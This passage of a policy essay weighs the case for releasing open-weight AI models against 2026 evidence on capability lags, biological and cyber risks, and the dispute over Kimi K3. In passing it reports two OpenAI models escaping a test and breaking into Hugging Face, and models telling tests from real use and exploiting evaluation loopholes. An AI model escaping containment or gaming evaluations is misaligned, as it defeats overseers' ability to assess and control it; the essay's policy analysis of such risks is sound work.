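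The first premise is also weaker than it looks. Brooks told Frazier and colleagues that 99% of the people and businesses using AI would not necessarily need a model at the "tip of the spear", but would need one that does useful work cheaply and that they can examine, modify and run in private. An open model a year behind the frontier might well meet those needs for the hospital's letters. The lag matters more to a start-up whose rivals use the best closed model, or to a researcher studying what the newest systems can do.

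Brooks also objects that the lag postpones hard questions about which risks matter, who decides what is acceptable and how much care a developer must take. That's fair, but waiting can also produce answers. Brooks writes that risks behind the frontier are increasingly well understood, while a frontier model's risks may be new. A developer that watched its closed model in use for a year would therefore learn something about the danger of publishing a similar one.

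### Digital feudalism and who pays

Brooks calls the world described in the second premise "digital feudalism", in which workers, small businesses and public agencies would have to automate their work with tools they could only rent. The phrase is a stronger version of the comparison with earlier digital services that he made to the senators in 2023.

Some of Brooks's own observations weaken that comparison. People stay on a social network because everyone else is there, but Brooks told Frazier and colleagues that AI models do not gain users in quite that way. Brooks also thought models were becoming a commodity, since rivals with enough computing power can reproduce most breakthroughs fairly quickly. If so, customers can leave a bad supplier more easily than a serf could leave a lord, and competition should limit prices. The comparison works better for control, because a customer who switches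 from one closed model to another still can't inspect or alter the new one.

Open weights would give customers that control, but somebody has to train the model first. Brooks attributes the concentration in AI to the cost of training, and publishing a model's weights doesn't reduce that cost for whoever trains the next one. He concedes that if progress depends on scale, only a few well-funded firms will be able to build frontier models. He adds that only firms with lucrative "side hustles" may be willing to share them without a direct return, and perhaps only for a time. Meta, which had its advertising business, was the obvious example and was already reconsidering. Openness can therefore spread control over finished models, but a few firms still decide whether to train another.

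The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of large technology companies, takes the objection further. It warns that they can use openness as a "fake veneer of positivity" while they consolidate their position. For example, if thousands of developers build on one company's free model, that company's tools and formats become the standard, and it can profit from whatever it sells alongside the model. A free model can also take customers from smaller firms that need to charge for theirs. Lohn describes cheap Chinese models undercutting American AI services in this way. Buyers benefit, but fewer companies may be able to pay for training.

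Brookings is more hopeful about the business case. Companies that publish weights can earn money by hosting models, adapting them for customers and selling agents that carry out multi-step tasks. Linux and Android show that profitable businesses can grow around open systems. But open-model companies still attract far less investment than OpenAI and Anthropic, and Brookings calls the analogy imperfect. Contributors can improve Linux a little at a time, while a new frontier model requires enormous spending before anyone can use it.

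The AI Now Institute wants governments to pay for shared computing power, open datasets and university research, especially in fields that private companies neglect. It also wants them to attach conditions to the money, such as open licences and public oversight, and to enforce competition law much more strictly. Brooks and Fang also proposed public investment, but their aim was national advantage and they mentioned no such conditions. Without such conditions, a company could accept public money for one open model and then keep its next model closed.

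A publicly funded model would still leave the hospital dependent on a legislature's budget, though voters have some influence over that budget and none over Meta's strategy. The government would also have to decide whether its own model was safe to publish, which again raises the question of evidence.

### How much evidence?

Brooks told Frazier and colleagues that restriction should be "a last resort, not a first resort". In the essay, Brooks writes that risk depends on the probability of harm, its consequences and the confidence in those estimates, and sets a minimum level of confidence that the evidence must reach before any restriction.

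Treating confidence as a third factor can mislead. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half the experts see a 1 in 100 chance that publishing a model will cause a $100 billion disaster, and the other half see a 1 in 10,000 chance. A regulator who trusts both groups equally should expect an average loss of $505 million. That figure already reflects the disagreement, so cutting it by four-fifths, to $101 million, because confidence is low would count the disagreement twice. Low confidence means that the true risk could be higher or lower than the estimate.

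Brooks's threshold of solid evidence makes more sense as a rule for governments. Anyone can imagine a disaster for any new technology, and a regulator who acted on every alarming estimate would ban a great deal. Brooks notes that Congress tends to produce its most drastic proposals just after a striking release, such as Llama or R1, and the threshold is a sensible protection against that. But Brooks's own warnings about digital feudalism, and about global reliance on Chinese models if America restricts its own, are also projections. Brooks would presumably answer that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to forbid something, which is a respectable political principle but doesn't reduce the danger.

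A government can lift a restriction next year but cannot recall a published model, which is a reason to wait when the evidence is thin and likely to improve soon. Brooks can reply that waiting also has lasting effects, since businesses settle on whichever models are available. The spread of Chinese models gives some support to this reply. Whether to wait depends on the harm in question, and for a model that might help someone start a pandemic, a few months' delay seems minor compared with the risk.

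Brooks compares AI with speech, groceries, electricity and the web, none of which people would let a government restrict without compelling evidence of harm. Medicines would support his argument less well. They are also useful, but regulators make companies prove that they are safe before selling them.

### The limits Brooks accepts

In the essay, Brooks accepts restrictions on technology that is intended for unlawful misuse or has no other plausible application, and he cites export rules for hacking software and weapons control systems as targeted interventions. For general-purpose models, his first priority is the government's ability to anticipate developments. He told Frazier and colleagues that the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, was essential for this, and that he worried about its uncertain future. He would also have officials check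 where existing law falls short. A previous British government asked 12 or 13 regulators whether they had the powers and resources to deal with AI in their fields, and by Brooks's account all but one said they did. That is mildly reassuring, although regulators may be reluctant to admit that they lack either.

If more proves necessary, Brooks would let governments require frontier developers to obtain an outside evaluation before release, share the findings with bodies such as the American centre or the UK AI Security Institute, and document a considered decision to release that accounts for known and foreseeable risks. He sees few compelling objections to this and notes that healthcare, finance, transport and nuclear power have similar requirements.

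These are real concessions that go further than Stability AI's request for public research on evaluation. An outside evaluator could find a danger that the developer had missed or chosen not to disclose. The written decision would make it harder to claim afterwards that nobody had foreseen the harm. Small developers might struggle with the cost, but the duties would fall only on frontier developers.

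The proposal has no way to stop a release. If the evaluator found that a model gives substantial help in making a pathogen, the developer could share the finding, record its reasons for going ahead and upload the weights that afternoon, having carried out all three of its duties. Brooks's general principle would let the government restrict a model with an unacceptable risk that no less burdensome measure could reduce, but officials would have to act before the upload. That would require a waiting period after the evaluation, the legal power to extend it and prior agreement on which results justify an extension. Nuclear and medicines regulators can refuse permission. Brooks adopts their demand for evidence but leaves the final decision to the developer.

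## How the argument stands against the evidence of 2026

Brooks's argument in 2025 depended on the factual claims that companies were keeping open models behind the frontier and that there was too little evidence of danger to justify restrictions. Measurements made in the year since are relevant to both claims.

### A gap of a few months

In 2024, Stability AI told NTIA that the gap between closed models and their open equivalents had shrunk from about 28 months to between eight and ten. The 28-month figure overstates the change because it measures the time between OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-J, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, even though OpenAI published GPT-2's full weights nine months after announcing the model. The eight- and ten-month figures, which compare Llama 2 and Falcon with GPT-3.5, are sounder.

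The 2026 figures for how far open models lag behind closed ones are lower. Epoch AI, a research institute that merges many benchmarks into one index, puts the average lag since January at four months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), by the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka, counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first reached a given score to when the weights of an open model with that score became public. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. The lag grows daily until a better open model appears, so Kimi was 93 days behind by 3 December. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open model, was 177 days behind.

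It isn't clear that the gap between open and closed models is still closing. On Raschka's measure, Llama 3.1 trailed by 71 days in 2024, DeepSeek's R1 by 130 and Kimi K3 by 95. Epoch AI had earlier put the average lag at three months. The measured gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, which developers are less able to train for. Mozilla found a wide gap in expert professional work, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by 92 Elo points. Under the usual Elo formula, graders would prefer the closed model's work about 63% of the time.

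Brooks's "poor cousin" complaint is weaker now that the hospital can download a model roughly as good as the best closed model of three or four months ago. The complaint still has some force against American companies, whose best open model is about twice as far behind.

The figures are also a problem for people who want open models kept behind the frontier. That policy gives defenders a few months to prepare, and the US government can't extend that time by restricting American companies while the leading open model is Chinese. If every American developer had stopped publishing open models in November, Raschka's figure for 3 December would still have been 93 days.

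The short lag also limits how long the evidence Brooks relies on stays valid. Stability AI advised NTIA to assume that open equivalents would quickly follow closed models, and it was right. A finding that open models are not yet dangerous may therefore hold for only a few months after a dangerous closed model appears.

### Four risks, a year later

Brooks cited findings of uncertainty about biological weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control from the first International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025. More than 100 independent experts wrote its successor, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. It covers evidence published before December 2025, so later evaluations have already made parts of it out of date.

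Developers are now less sure that their models pose no biological weapons risk. In 2025, several added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. Models also outperform PhD-level experts on some biology and chemistry tasks, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. According to the 2026 report, it is still hard to assess how much material barriers hold back would-be attackers. Brooks can fairly say that nobody has demonstrated the harm, but users of an open model can remove or bypass most safeguards of the kind these developers added.

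The report also covers specialised biological AI tools, which are a separate problem from chatbots. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary by the think tank BISI, 23% of the best-performing tools have high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those are fully open source. Only 3% of the 375 tools surveyed have any safeguards.

The evidence on cyberattacks has changed most. In one competition, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, and criminals and state-linked groups were already using AI in their operations. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks and Safeguards* recounts that the experts nevertheless concluded AI was not yet carrying out attacks fully on its own. By July, two OpenAI models had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face. Those models were closed, which counts against the assumption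 that keeping weights private is enough to prevent attacks.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published that same month, measured the gap between open and closed models. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, from beginner to expert level. It also ran them on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On the short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. On the network, it got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months.

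The test shows that attacking a computer network is getting cheaper, since a full run cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and about $85 with the closed models. The open models' own safeguards barely interfered. However, the simulated network had no active defenders, so the test doesn't show that GLM-5.2 could break into a well-guarded company.

British and American government testers then examined Kimi K3. It beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin on offensive cyber tasks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Its safeguards did not stop it from assisting with attacks. A general index can therefore understate how far an open model trails the frontier on the skill that worries regulators.

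Brooks's appeal to uncertainty has held up best on manipulation. The 2026 report describes real cases of people using AI to manipulate others, but does not find that the practice is widespread.

The report's experts judge that current systems lack the capabilities to escape human control permanently, though they are improving in relevant areas. The experts also find that models distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations more often than before, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed before release. This is a problem for Brooks because the main duty he would accept for frontier developers is an outside evaluation before release. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists tests of worst-case misuse, including deliberate retraining, among the priorities for open models.

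### When proof may come too late

For a rare but enormous harm, the solid evidence that Brooks asks for may come only with the disaster itself.

In the 2025 post *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated such a harm from open models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. COVID-19 killed around 30 million people, and Greenblatt thinks such models would raise the yearly chance of a comparable pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of exactly 0.1 points would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year. Greenblatt's overall estimate, which is very uncertain, is about 100,000 expected deaths a year, mostly from a small chance of a very deadly event. At $1 million to $10 million per life, the yearly cost is between $100 billion and $1 trillion.

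Greenblatt still thinks the benefits of releasing such models probably outweigh the deaths, and advises people worried about AI takeover not to campaign against release, because outside researchers can use open weights to study how to keep AI under control. Greenblatt puts the chance of a takeover at roughly 30%, so even a small reduction would matter a great deal. One reader objected that safety researchers had mostly worked with small models and barely used DeepSeek's largest ones. Greenblatt expects the harms of release to outweigh the benefits once models can significantly speed up AI research, perhaps by half, or can copy themselves and keep running without human help.

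Brooks can't simply adopt this conclusion, because he defends openness mainly for privacy, competition and independence. Greenblatt doubts that such benefits would be large enough to justify open release. They would have to add between 0.1% and 1% to GDP, compared with a closed release of the same model.

Brooks could reply that the death toll depends on a guess about how many competent bioterrorists there are, and that governments shouldn't forbid a technology on that basis. He could also point to Greenblatt's view that much better screening of synthetic DNA orders, one of the outer defences Brooks already favours, might eliminate most of the risk at this level of capability. The second reply is good if the screening comes before the release, but Greenblatt notes that it is not yet in place.

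The blogger Scott Alexander also does not call for a ban now, though he doubts that open weights can last. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, published in August 2026, he argues that closed models are about six months ahead, which would give their developers time to warn of a takeover threat and prepare for it. He thinks the public resists precautions but reacts strongly after a first attack, so campaigning for a ban now would use up political goodwill and fail anyway. He expects that first attack to be small, because most bioterrorists are incompetent and AI should make them twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. He also accepts that open weights may determine whether people own their AI or depend on a few corporations.

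The six months may be an overestimate, given Raschka's 93 days. More seriously, Alexander acknowledges that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI progress so fast, that a small attack may not come in time to serve as a warning. A ban after the warning would also stop only new releases. It would work if the models already published could do only limited damage, which nobody can be sure of in advance.

### Whether the defences are ready

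Brooks relies on banks, security firms and other outside defenders to stop harm that an open model might make easier. An October 2026 report in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* tests this on one program, the Firefox browser. Firefox's developers publish security fixes in the source code before users receive the update, and this delay was long enough for GLM 5.3, an open model, to turn such fixes into working attacks on six releases.

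The break-in at Hugging Face supports Brooks's side. Closed models' safeguards hindered the company's defenders and an open model did not, which is good evidence that defenders benefit from open models. The incident doesn't show that defenders benefit more than attackers do, and closed developers could fix part of the problem by giving vetted defenders fewer restrictions.

In cybersecurity, Brooks could reasonably argue for faster updates instead of fewer models. That argument is weaker in biology. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, warns that a capable model might quickly help someone weaponise a virus, while defending against that virus would take years even in the best case.

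### Ten small increases

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in 2025, it trained copies of the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, to see how much harm others could do with it. The copies performed worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already judged to be below its threshold for high risk. They may have been slightly more capable in biology than other open models, but they did not substantially advance the frontier of open models. OpenAI treated these results as a reason to release the weights.

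It is a much better test than checking whether the published version refuses dangerous requests, and the comparison follows the logic of marginal risk. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, objects that this standard is a "moving target". CFG's *Can open weight models ever be safe* points out that DeepSeek and Alibaba released similarly capable models within weeks, without comparable evaluations. Those models then became part of the baseline for the next release.

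Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten developers publish models in turn, and each model raises the existing risk by 10%. Each developer can truthfully say that its own contribution is small, but together they have raised the risk by about 160% (1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6), and nobody had to justify the total increase.

Brooks could reply that refusing the tenth release would not undo the first nine, so it is fair to judge the tenth developer on what its own model adds. He could also reply that defences improve over time. If each release raised the risk by 10% and defences then cut it by 10%, the risk after ten releases would be about 0.9 times its starting level. The first reply is right about a single release, but it leaves nobody responsible for the combined increase. The second depends on defences keeping pace, which the Firefox test gives some reason to doubt. A regulator could also compare the risk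 with each new model to the risk at a fixed date, say January 2025, and limit the total increase.

### Stages, tiers and filtered training

Several proposals fall between releasing everything and forbidding release. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), also from CFG, sets out tiers of access based on a risk assessment. A developer would need credible evidence of safety before releasing a model's weights, which reverses Brooks's burden of proof.

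The stages that Thinking Machines proposes could include hosted fine-tuning and access for vetted defenders. Before publishing its Inkling models, the company ran its own tests, had four outside organisations test for different dangers, and fine-tuned the models to find their worst-case capabilities. It concluded that the models were unlikely to add material risk beyond existing open models. The company calls such a finding "important but not sufficient", and it also considered whether Inkling would make existing harmful capabilities easier to use. But its main comparison was with existing models, so the problem of small increases in risk remains.

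Staged release appeals to a developer that doesn't yet know how dangerous its model is. But users have to wait longer, and if the first stage is long, a Chinese competitor three or four months behind could publish a similar model before the American weights come out.

Developers could also try to remove the danger before release by leaving hazardous material out of the training data. Thinking Machines is interested in doing this for dangerous abilities that depend on specialised knowledge, but calls it "an active research question rather than an established solution". Greenblatt guesses that removing virology data could cut the risk by a factor of two or three, even though somebody could later train the model on that data.

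### The dispute over Kimi K3

Robin Rombach, the chief executive of Black Forest Labs, warned G7 leaders in June 2026 that "a climate of fear around open technology" would leave the world reliant on a handful of firms. He also asked governments for safety tools, evaluation standards and targeted regulation, and welcomed new laws against sexual deepfakes. He told them the company's latest open models had shown over ten times fewer vulnerabilities to sexual deepfakes and child abuse material than open models from large technology firms. That is encouraging if it holds up, but the company made the comparison itself, and the ratio doesn't show how many vulnerabilities remain.

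Moonshot announced Kimi K3 a month later, and it performed nearly as well as the best American models, which alarmed officials in Washington. The year before, the Commerce Department had considered adding several Chinese AI developers to its Entity List, which would in effect have barred American companies from using their models without a licence. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent now raised the possibility of sanctions. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that a White House official accused Moonshot of distillation, or training K3 on the outputs of an Anthropic model. Bessent also wanted Chinese models held to American standards, but Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) notes that detailed safety standards for American models did not yet exist.

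The industry replied on 24 July with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which compares open weights to the open-source software behind most of the internet. PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter* reports that it had 77 signatories at first. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, leaving Anthropic as the only frontier developer that declined to sign. Google and OpenAI, like Anthropic, sell access to closed models, so commercial interest alone doesn't explain who signed.

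Amodei responded on 27 July that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He wrote that barring American businesses from using Chinese models would protect American AI companies from competition but would do nothing to stop attackers. He wanted tighter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He disagreed with the letter's claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers.

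Washington "debated a ban and declined it", as Mozilla put it in September. Brooks would have wanted this result, though the immediate threat was a restriction on Chinese models, and the letter's signatories included companies with large businesses to protect.

Amodei and Brooks both reject a general ban and accept testing before release, so their positions are closer than the dispute suggests. Amodei doesn't say what should happen when an open model fails the tests. If failure blocks publication, the policy becomes a ban on open models above some level of capability, and Alexander reports that the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. If failure has no consequence, testing adds little to the documented release decision that Brooks already accepts. Amodei also concedes that testing would have to be global to work, and would therefore need the Chinese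 government's agreement.
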